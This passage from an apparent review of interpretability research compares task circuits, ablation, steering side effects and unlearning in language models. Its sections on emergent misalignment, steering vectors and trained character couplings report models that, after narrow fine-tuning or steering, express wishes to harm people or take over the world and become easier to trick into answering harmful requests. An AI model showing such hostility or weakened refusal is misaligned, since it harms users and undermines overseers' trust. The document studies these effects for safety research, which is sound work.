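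Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the analysis. They found that GPT-2 Medium used 25 heads in both the names task and the colours task, four only in the names task and three only in the colours task. The tasks therefore shared 25 of 32 heads, a Jaccard index of 78%. The model has 384 heads, so random sets of 29 and 28 heads would have an index of about 4%.

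The comparison also explained why GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, although it preferred the right name every time. Its inhibition heads were active on the colours task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the names task, accuracy on the colours task rose to 93.7%. The copying mechanism already worked, and the low score came mostly from a poor signal about what to copy.

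Merullo and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected them to need similar steps, so 78% is not typical. For contrast, they cite a task in which GPT-2 Small has to continue a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a number greater than 42. The circuit for that task shares essentially no heads with the circuit for the names task.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

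Han and colleagues made a much wider comparison, using 46 tasks in four domains based on networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as whether "keys" takes "is" or "are". Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after winning a competition. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used only the tasks on which it got both versions of a problem right in at least 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 25%.

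Each task's list contained the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions for that task. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, so the domains are distinct. They are not independent, because 3.0% is sixty times the chance level of 0.05%. The overlaps are raw Jaccard values, so they can fairly be compared with chance. In the smallest model, each list had 1,311 neurons. Two random lists would share one or two of them, whereas lists from different domains shared about 80 and lists from the same domain about 260.

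Han and colleagues then ablated neurons for each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. They ran the model on the second task, but gave the neurons that mattered for the first task the activity they would have had on the alternative version of the second task's problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 when they came from different domains.

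| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

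Language is the most separate domain, though its 1.0% overlap with the others is still twenty times the overlap expected by chance. Social reasoning is the least convincing case. Its ablation result was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), and disabling neurons from other domains lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half the drop caused by disabling the neurons of other social tasks.

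Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the neurons might group by subject matter rather than by kind of reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which has learned many of the words but can't do most of the tasks. It got both versions right on 77% of language pairs but only 3% to 9% of pairs in the other domains. These scores were below the guessing rate because it tended to rank the same answer higher in both versions. The grouping was much weaker in GPT-2 and almost disappeared without the language tasks. Measures of the prompts' similarity in wording or meaning also recovered the four domains less well than the neurons did.

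This is good evidence that the grouping depends on solving the tasks, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Any overlap that came from the form of the answers would also be missing in GPT-2, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions makes little use of neurons that choose between answers. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two solved examples before the question, so some of their overlap may come from following that template. Three of the social tasks also had two solved examples, which may help explain why physical reasoning overlapped most with other domains.

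### When overlap and performance disagree

Hanna and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which a circuit had to be able to do the task without help from the rest of the network. They compared five tasks on the form of language, such as grammatical agreement, with five "functional" tasks on its use, such as naming a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

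For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections between components that would preserve 85% of the model's performance while every other connection carried activity from a misleading prompt. They call this measure faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the intact model's performance, m_C is its performance when only the circuit works normally, and m_0 is its performance when no part of the model does. A circuit with F = 1 does the task as well as the whole network.

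The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between one of each. Nearly all the overlaps were above chance, but pairs of form tasks overlapped only slightly more than other pairs. Differences in circuit size limit how high the overlap can be. The circuit for subject-verb agreement used 0.71% of the connections and the one for coloured objects used 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed 0.71/3.00, or 0.24, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

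Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between two form tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two kinds, depending on the direction. Although all these figures are low, the five form tasks fell into their own cluster when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them. The division was clearer when they built the circuits from whole components or from neurons instead of connections.

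Overlap and faithfulness can give different results because overlap gives every connection the same weight. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, for an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The first circuit may still perform the second task quite well if the shared 20 contribute most to performance on that task, but it will fail if they contribute little. Hanna and colleagues therefore consider faithfulness a valid measure of similarity too, though they acknowledge that a circuit can score well partly because it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

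Some of the overlap came from connections that all the circuits shared. These ran mostly between the MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer, and extended through the whole depth of the network. Removing this "MLP backbone" at least halved the size of each circuit, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Two functional tasks with no sentences, simple sums and repeating a random token, still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the form tasks, so the functional tasks did not overlap with the form tasks just because they were written in sentences.

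### Attention heads that many tasks need

It is also possible to look for important components without using paired prompts. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, disabled random groups of attention heads by setting their output to zero, then measured the model's accuracy. They fitted the results with the equation

accuracy = β + Σ φ_j x_j + error

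where β is the model's normal accuracy, φ_j is 1 if head j is disabled and 0 if not, and x_j is the effect of disabling it. The fitting method pushes most of the effects to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter for any one task. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, but about 100 runs were enough to find some of the important ones.

Disabling the top five mathematics heads in that model reduced its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 40.6 points, while its average on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0. Two of the heads caused most of the loss. Earlier research had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

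This is strong evidence that some heads matter much more for mathematics than for other abilities. But it describes the heads that remained after a filter. The search also turned up "universal" heads that affected several tasks, and Bair and colleagues removed these from the lists and studied them separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling any one of them changed the scores by the following number of points:

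| Test | Without L1H29 | Without L1H31 | Without L0H31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −81.3 | −81.2 | −5.8 |
| Code | −63.4 | −40.9 | −47.0 |
| General benchmarks | −37.9 | −25.8 | −13.2 |
| Swearing and rhyming | +0.3 | −8.0 | −6.7 |

L1H29 is a single attention head in the second layer. The model's output without it suggests a broad failure, which would look like a loss of mathematical ability if a tester gave only the mathematics test. On word problems, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On one of the coding tests, it kept writing a function to check for prime numbers, regardless of the question. On multiple-choice tests, it gave every option an extremely low probability. "Universal" is a slight exaggeration, since the average for swearing and rhyming did not fall. Heads like this could contribute to a general factor in benchmark scores, but only if they worked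 better in some models than in others.

In two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found heads with a narrower effect. Disabling one of them lowered the model's accuracy to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The average on three other benchmarks hardly changed. A tester who gave this model only WMDP could wrongly conclude that it had no hazardous knowledge. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head helps answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. The other three benchmarks also have fixed options, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The researchers found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model.

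### Why the studies differ

These studies examined different parts of different models, and they selected them in different ways.

| Study | Parts compared | How researchers selected them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Attention heads | Paired prompts, top 2% at each stage | 78% overlap between two tasks |
| Han and colleagues | Neurons | Paired prompts, top 0.1% | 12.9% overlap within domains, 3.0% across |
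| Hanna and colleagues | Mainly connections | Paired prompts, enough to keep 85% of performance | Little grouping by overlap, more by faithfulness |
| Bair and colleagues | Attention heads | Disabling random groups, top five | Some heads specific to a task, some that many tasks need |

How much two tasks appear to share depends heavily on the size of the components being compared. One MLP in the smallest of Han and colleagues' models contains 32,768 neurons. Two tasks could use entirely different neurons in it, and the MLP would still count as shared in an analysis that treats it as one component. Han and colleagues studied the neurons inside each MLP, whereas Hanna and colleagues used "neuron" to mean a single number in the vector that a component adds to the residual stream.

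Han and colleagues also measured activity only at the last token of the prompt. When a sum is written in words, the network processes much of it at earlier tokens, so their overlap measure could miss neurons that process "veintidós" for both addition and some other task.

Han and colleagues found an overlap of 9.9% among language tasks, fairly close to the 15% found by Hanna and colleagues. The results differ more for overlap between language tasks and other tasks, which was 1.0% in one study and 11% in the other. Larger circuits may explain part of this difference. When Han and colleagues expanded their lists from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, overlap between domains rose from 3.0% to 10.2%, while overlap within domains rose only from 12.9% to 14.1%. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but 10.2% is still four times the chance level. Disabling the neurons in the longer lists also spread damage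 further, lowering performance in Qwen2.5-32B by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains.

The 0.1% lists thus seem to capture the most specialised neurons, which are probably far fewer than a task needs. Hanna and colleagues required their circuits to keep 85% of performance, and the circuits they built from whole components included about a quarter of the model on average.

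The use of paired prompts is another possible explanation. The prompts in each pair share a language, a format and a kind of problem. A neuron that helps with any of these may have the same activity on both prompts, so its attribution would be zero. Han and colleagues' main ablation has the same limitation, because replacing a neuron's activity with its activity on the other prompt changes nothing if the two are identical. Both attribution and ablation could therefore miss a neuron that every task needs.

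Their control experiments test part of this explanation. In Qwen2.5-32B, they disabled the selected neurons in two other ways, setting their activity to zero or to its average over a body of text. Both methods remove contributions that a swap would leave in place. If the neurons had also supported general processing that the swap left intact, the losses in other domains should have grown.

| Neurons disabled | Swap: own domain / others | Average: own domain / others | Zero: own domain / others |
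|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Losses in other domains grew slightly for the language neurons and shrank for the other neurons, so the paired prompts do not seem to have hidden much general processing by the listed neurons. Losses within each domain also shrank, in most cases by well over half, because a swap pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer as well as removing information. That push accounts for part of the headline loss of 25.9 points.

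But all three versions used lists that came from paired prompts. The lists left out neurons that behave the same way on both prompts, so the controls did not disable them. It is still unknown whether any neurons are needed for all 46 tasks. Researchers could test this by disabling random groups of neurons, as Bair and colleagues did with heads, or by comparing each prompt with unrelated text. Hanna and colleagues did find a backbone using paired prompts, so pairing does not cancel everything that tasks share. But they studied whole MLPs, and in a block with thousands of neurons, some will almost certainly differ between two prompts.

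### Limits of ablation

Ablation can overstate how much a task depends on a component. Hanna and colleagues warn that a component's output is rarely zero in normal use, so setting it to zero gives later layers an unusual input. The model may then fail because of that input, even if the component did nothing for the task. This could apply to the universal heads. If L1H29 adds nearly the same vector to the stream on every prompt, later layers may need that vector to function, even though it carries no information about the question. Replacing the head's output with its average would help show whether the task depends on information from the head or only on this constant vector, because the average would keep the vector in place.

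Researchers can also compare targeted damage with random damage. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to reproduce two language disorders that follow brain injury. They disabled model components in two ways, by setting their outputs to zero and by replacing their weights with random values. Damaging components they had linked to a disorder produced more systematic, disorder-like impairments than damaging the same number of random components, so the amount of damage alone doesn't explain the impairments.

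The opposite error arises when two heads can each do the same job. Disabling either one may then have no effect, while disabling both does serious damage. Suppose that disabling both lowers the score by 40 points and disabling only one leaves it unchanged. Bair and colleagues' method disables many heads in each run, but its equation has no term for two heads acting together. If each head were disabled in a random 10% of runs, the fit would attribute a loss of only about 4 points to each, because the other head is disabled in just a tenth of the runs where the first is.

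There is some sign of this in their results. They tried choosing five heads one at a time, testing every remaining head again after each removal. They also tried choosing the five heads that did the most damage individually. The first method always found a more damaging set:

| Task | Loss when retesting after each removal | Loss from the five worst individual heads |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 55.4 points | 47.9 points |
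| Code | 20.0 points | 17.0 points |
| Swearing | 87.5 points | 59.9 points |
| Rhyming | 59.3 points | 43.4 points |

This pattern would appear if some heads mattered only when others were missing, although these are single comparisons without error ranges. A network may also compensate within a single run. Later layers work from whatever is in the stream, so when one head's contribution disappears, a later head that normally does little may become more active and make up for it. A small loss after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a task doesn't use the ablated component. For the same reason, Han and colleagues' average loss of 2.5 points across domains may understate how much the domains share.

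### Double dissociation

A network's internal activity can differ clearly between two tasks even if the abilities behind them can't be separated. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish a model's internal activity on ordinary text from its activity on sums. It was 100% accurate at every layer after the embedding layer, even when the sums were written in words. But it classified word problems that require arithmetic as language. The classifier had learned to separate kinds of input, which need not correspond to separate abilities. Kisako and colleagues say that interventions that harm only one ability would be stronger evidence.

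A dissociation is a result in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. It can be misleading if one task is harder than the other. Suppose that mathematics and grammar depend on the same resource, but mathematics needs more of it. Mild damage to that resource could ruin the model's mathematics and leave its grammar intact, even though neither ability has components of its own.

A double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs mathematics but not grammar and another does the reverse, makes this explanation much less likely. If the abilities differed only in how much they needed one resource, the same ability should suffer first every time. Han and colleagues found a double dissociation, since disabling language neurons mainly affected language tasks and disabling formal-reasoning neurons mainly affected formal ones. They also give one example from written answers, in which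 they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons disabled, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. With its physical-reasoning neurons disabled, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

This supports specificity because it suggests that the scores depend on more than one common resource, but it does not prove that the abilities belong to separate modules. In an invented example, two groups of neurons, X and Y, both contribute to addition and to reading Spanish. X supplies 70% of what addition needs and 30% of what reading needs, and Y supplies the rest. The model passes a test if it keeps at least half of what that test needs.

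| Damage | What addition keeps | Addition test | What reading keeps | Reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Pass | 100% | Pass |
| X disabled | 30% | Fail | 70% | Pass |
| Y disabled | 70% | Pass | 30% | Fail |

The test results form a perfect double dissociation, even though both abilities use both groups of neurons. Continuous scores would reveal the sharing here, because each kind of damage would lower both scores by different amounts. Neither experiment would reveal a third component that both abilities need equally, because neither damages it. A model could therefore show a clean double dissociation between addition and Spanish and still lose both if an attention head like L1H29 stopped working.

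## Interventions on one behaviour that change others

Ablation shows what a model loses when a component stops working. People who deploy models usually want to change a behaviour rather than remove it, so they fine-tune a model to be friendlier or steer it to make fewer things up. If the change also alters a second behaviour, earlier test results for it no longer apply.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, cite research in which training a model to respond more warmly also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user. Suppose a shop tests its model on sums in Spanish and then fine-tunes it to sound friendlier. If a customer wrongly insists that 44 and 22 make 68, the model may now agree. It may still add as well as before, but its earlier test score no longer predicts the totals it will give customers.

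Intervening on one behaviour and measuring another also provides causal evidence, which leaderboard correlations can't, because researchers compare the same model before and after a single change. If the second behaviour shifts by more than chance would explain, the change caused the shift.

When an intervention on one behaviour changes another, it is hard to tell why. The two behaviours may depend on a shared component. The intervention may also have been broader than intended, for instance if the training examples of warmth were full of agreement. Or it may have disrupted the network so much that unrelated behaviours suffered. In each case the second behaviour's earlier test score is out of date, but only the first explanation describes how the original network worked.

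### Side effects of steering

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters towards refusing less, hallucinating less or showing less bias, and then measured the side effects on their other behaviours. The tests used 18 datasets covering nine areas: refusal of harmful requests, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and normative judgement, which includes moral dilemmas and political opinions.

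The study compared five steering methods. Most of them average the model's internal activity separately over examples with and without the behaviour, and use the difference as the direction to add or remove. The others use the direction along which the activity varies most.

Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (s_d − y_d)² )

where y_d is the original score on dataset d, s_d is the score after steering, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the target area. If steering moves four scores by +10, −10, +10 and −10 points, the entanglement is 10 points, although the average change is zero. It is also 10 if one score moves by 20 points and the other three stay where they were. The measure therefore gives the size of the side effects but not their direction, or how many behaviours they reached.

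Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, whichever area Siu and colleagues steered. Entanglement for these two areas exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% on the other two models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2% in every case.

That last result is encouraging for anyone relying on an old arithmetic score, but it partly depends on how the researchers chose their settings. They discarded any combination of layer and steering strength that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, which probably removed many settings that would have damaged reasoning. Without the filter, overall entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination.

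The side effects also varied between models and methods. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Suppressing refusal severely affected explicit bias and moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed them in Qwen-2.5-7B. Even within Llama-3.1-8B, two methods for reducing unsupported claims had opposite effects on another kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts the text it has been given. Siu and colleagues conclude that entanglement depends on the combination of method, model and target behaviour. A tester therefore can't rely on a fixed list of the behaviours that suppressing refusal affects.

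They suggest that models store many concepts in overlapping directions, so moving along one direction shifts several concepts. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and call their study descriptive. In their results, two methods with the same target in the same model had substantially different side effects, so two behaviours sharing a component can't be the whole explanation.

### Separating the side effect from the intended effect

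A steering vector can encode information unrelated to the behaviour it is named after. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tried to remove the unrelated information. They steered three models on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and found that the models became easier to trick into answering harmful requests.

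They then learned a single direction to take out of each vector. If **v** is the steering vector and **r** is a direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

**v*** = **v** − (**r** · **v**) **r**

which leaves nothing pointing along **r**. They chose **r** by optimisation, so that the model would refuse harmful requests at least as often as it did without steering, while keeping the intended effect and not refusing more harmless requests. For comparison, they also removed the direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the three behaviours and seven ways of making the request.

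| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 104.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 112.6% |

A model can become more or less power-seeking without becoming easier to misuse. A slightly different steering vector can have nearly the same main effect without the side effect, so a side effect is weaker evidence that two behaviours share a component.

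The original vector may not have consisted of two distinct parts, and Li and Kasneci describe the harmful part as separable but "tightly entangled" with the rest. In both Qwen models, harmful requests succeeded less often with the corrected vector than with no steering, so the correction did more than undo the damage, probably because the optimisation rewards extra refusal. The separation also needed careful constraints. On Llama-3.1-8B with the corrigibility vector, dropping the requirement to keep the intended effect changed the shift from +1.75 to −1.34 on a ten-point scale. When Li and Kasneci also dropped the limit on refusing harmless requests, such refusals rose by about 50 points.

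### Links that training creates

Other side effects come from what a model learned earlier. Hahm and colleagues call two behaviours coupled if fine-tuning a model to show one also brings out the other. They deliberately created such couplings using three invented characters. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Another character loves owls and acacia trees, and the third is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity.

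The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 documents about a character, such as encyclopaedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels, mixed with ordinary web text. The model learned only to predict the next token.
2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed just one of the character's two behaviours. For Ducky, these were explanations of science in the rubber-duck style.

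They ran this on Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, and used another model to judge 100 responses for each behaviour.

| Training | The behaviour in the questions and answers | The character's other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | At or near 0% | 0% |
| Questions and answers only | Rises | 0% |
| Documents, then questions and answers | Rises | 23% to 93% |

The middle row shows that the original models did not link rubber ducks with hostility to friendship, since training on the first did not change the second. The documents created the link by describing both as traits of one character. Hahm and colleagues had expected that strengthening one trait would make the model act like a character who has it, and so show that character's other traits. They leave the internal mechanism to future work.

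After the first stage, the link exists but a behavioural test can't detect it. A tester who asked the model about friendship at that point would correctly find nothing wrong, but that finding would no longer hold after the harmless-looking fine-tuning that followed.

Couplings can also combine. When the researchers added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of responses, even though no document had mentioned ducks and whisky together. The corresponding figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

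To check that the effect was specific, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the document-trained Qwen model on similar but different behaviours, such as loving cats instead of owls. The coupled behaviour then appeared in 0% to 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% after the matching fine-tuning. However, the instructions for writing the owl character's documents stated that anyone who prefers a different animal prefers a different tree. The model may have learned that exception from the documents, so this case is weaker evidence that couplings are naturally selective. Training on a thousand documents about one character is also much more concentrated than ordinary training, and nobody yet knows how often ordinary training creates such links.

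A steering experiment suggests that these couplings don't arise only because the vector for one behaviour contains some of the vector for the other. Hahm and colleagues steered the document-trained model towards one behaviour, and the other appeared in up to 90% of responses. They then extracted a vector for the second behaviour and removed its overlap from the first vector. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of responses, depending on the character. These are the highest rates from a search over layers and steering strengths, and the effect appeared only in limited ranges of both. But the same steering did not have this effect in a model that had not been trained on the documents, so the connection must come from what the document-trained model learned from them.

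### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of training on one behaviour unexpectedly changing others dates from 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They named this "emergent misalignment". A tester who had checked the model's attitude to users before the fine-tuning would have had no reason to expect it to change, because the fine-tuning data was only about code.

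In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original result relied heavily on eight questions chosen because their answers were interesting. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those eight questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models, using 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and compared the two to control for any harm that comes from fine-tuning in general.

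GPT-4o became misaligned again, but of the twelve open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs. Larger models were affected more (a correlation of 0.67), though the largest models account for most of this trend.

The timing of the two behaviours during training helps show whether they depend on each other. Across the seven runs in which an open model became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without a significant difference in misalignment. In five of the seven, stopping at that checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task. The models could therefore learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly hostile to a degree that this test could detect. By contrast, all twelve models trained on reckless medical advice became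 misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of the task. But that training data is itself about harming people, so it was much closer to the test questions than the insecure code was.

Of the 15 runs on code in which a model became misaligned or less truthful, only five showed both side effects. A company that retested for only one would often miss the other.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes work by several groups that have proposed a shared internal cause. One group found features for a "misaligned persona" that can steer the behaviour. Another, Soligo and colleagues, extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different harmful datasets and found them highly similar, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). On this view,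 training on bad advice or bad code strengthens one general direction, which then affects answers everywhere.

Li and colleagues tested this on a wider range of training data. In one model, Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. They then removed directions from the version trained on medical advice:

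| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own misalignment direction | 1.30% |
| The direction from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

If both kinds of training had strengthened the same direction, removing either version of it should have helped. The result comes from one model and one pair of datasets, but that is enough to refute the claim that a single direction always explains the effect.

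Their alternative explanation is that misalignment spreads to questions that resemble the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each of 822 questions was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer questions got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the questions to average out noise and reported the result from the best layer, so the relationship is probably weaker for any single question. In three of the four datasets, closer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more ways to answer harmfully.

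I would not read this as evidence against shared components. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for a middle position, in which some questions share more components than others, instead of all depending on one switch for good and bad character. It found that fine-tuning shifted the network's activity on training prompts and test prompts in moderately to highly overlapping ways, and that activity before fine-tuning could help predict alignment scores afterwards. Questions that produce similar activity presumably use many of the same components.

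### Removing knowledge

Developers sometimes use a process called unlearning to try to make a model forget something, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. Su (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, compared the damage this did to other knowledge in the same field with the damage to knowledge in distant fields. The damage weakened with distance from the forgotten material but extended to other fields. The best predictor of the damage was how the forgotten material related to the test questions, which Su could measure before removing anything.

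*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern inside the network, where items that produced activity closer to that of the forgotten material were damaged more. This resembles Li and colleagues' result for misalignment, although their intervention added a behaviour rather than removing information. The study measured damage by how much the wording of the answers differed from the original model's, so part of it may be a change in phrasing rather than lost knowledge.

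The standard for unlearning is a model trained from the start without the unwanted material, and *Position* (2026) argues that a capability which came from that material should disappear too. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) therefore counts a loss as collateral damage only if retraining would have avoided it. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 90% on harmless chemistry questions, a model retrained without the hazardous chemistry scores 82%, and the unlearned model scores 70%. Of the 20 points lost, 8 are due to the missing material and 12 are collateral damage.

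Those twelve points may be a sign of shared representations. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which standard unlearning methods could remove isolated facts, such as biographies of invented authors, but damaged performance on related harmless tasks when the target was hazardous knowledge with legitimate uses. In the second case, a chemistry score from before the removal would be a poor guide to the model's chemistry ability afterwards, even if the test covered none of the removed knowledge.

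### Tendencies and abilities

Most of the side effects in these experiments were changes in a model's dispositions (what it tends to do), such as flattering a user, praising acacias or threatening people. The unlearning studies mainly concern what a model knows or can do. The distinction matters because a model that starts giving hostile answers can still give kind ones, whereas rewording a question won't restore knowledge of chemistry that a model has lost.

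Some tests do not separate ability from disposition. SteeringSafety scores models on moral dilemmas by whether they pick the right answer, but a steered model might still recognise that answer and choose another. A disposition can also hide an ability, as when a model refuses a request it could fulfil. Siu and colleagues avoided steering models towards more refusal because in earlier research this had made models refuse every request.

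Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three small models along two scales used in surveys of human values. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. When they steered along one scale, the models also moved along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 times as much. Accuracy on 1,000 general-knowledge and reasoning questions also fell by 2.4 to 4.4 points.

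These two results have different units, so we can't use them to calculate how many times more entangled values are than abilities. But a shift in one set of values clearly came with a large shift in the other, while the models kept most of their measured ability. The two value scales also correlate in surveys of people, at 0.47 across countries, so the models may have learned that the two kinds of values tend to occur together.

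### States that normal use never reaches

An intervention can also link behaviours that are unconnected in the untouched model. Adding a steering vector, like setting a component's output to zero, can give later layers unusual input, and Li and Kasneci note that steering can harm fluency and general ability. If a strong vector made a model worse at both addition and reading Spanish, the two abilities might still use separate components when the model runs without the vector.

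The filter in SteeringSafety reduces this problem by rejecting settings that change ordinary answers too much. Researchers can also add a random vector of the same size as the steering vector, as Nayan and colleagues did when they steered evaluation awareness. If random vectors do the same damage, the damage does not depend on the steering vector's particular direction.

Fine-tuning raises a related problem because it changes the network. If a model becomes hostile only after it has already learned to write insecure code, the continued training may have created the connection between the two behaviours.

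Prompts avoid both problems because they don't change the parameters or add anything to the activity from outside. Hahm and colleagues prompted their document-trained model to show one of a character's two behaviours, without mentioning the other. The other still appeared in 45% to 56% of responses, depending on the character, and in none from the model that had not been trained on the documents. This is better evidence of a link in ordinary use than steering can give. A company that ships a model with a steering vector attached needs to retest it whether or not the original model had any shared component, because its customers will normally use the model in the disrupted state.

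## What internal evidence adds to a behavioural test

Studying a network's internal activity takes more work than marking its answers, and it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders often don't have for commercial models. After a model scores poorly on the Spanish sums, a tester could spend the same effort on more sums, so internal evidence is worth gathering only if it reveals something that further behavioural tests would miss. Arithmetic is a good place to check whether it does, because researchers have compared the components a model uses with the answers it gives on individual sums.

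### Same answers, different mechanisms

A model that has memorised all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers and a model that adds digit by digit will both score 100% on any test of two-digit sums, but only the second can answer 144 + 22. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that models with identical behaviour may produce it by very different computations, and that testers may not find out until a model fails in use.

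Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally. Two hypotheses about a model, θ and θ′, are equivalent under a test if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

for every set of results D that the test could produce. No analysis of the results can then favour either hypothesis. Santos-Grueiro's subject is whether a model's good conduct is genuine, but the definition also fits the memorising model and the adding model on a two-digit test.

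A tester can separate those two with a few three-digit sums, but only after thinking of the variation that matters.

Trained models that make similarly accurate predictions can differ in how much they reuse internal representations. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes models trained on artificial sequences in which the same function could appear in different "languages". One model predicted the sequences about as well as another but reused its representation of the function much less at the position tested. It also did badly when the researchers masked the prompt, so the ordinary prediction score had not revealed a difference that affected its behaviour elsewhere.

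### One circuit and four formats

De Varda and colleagues tested directly whether a model's internal activity predicts success in a new format. They used problems that involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits each. They gave every problem to thirteen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in numerals, English, Spanish and Italian, each time after one worked example in the same format.

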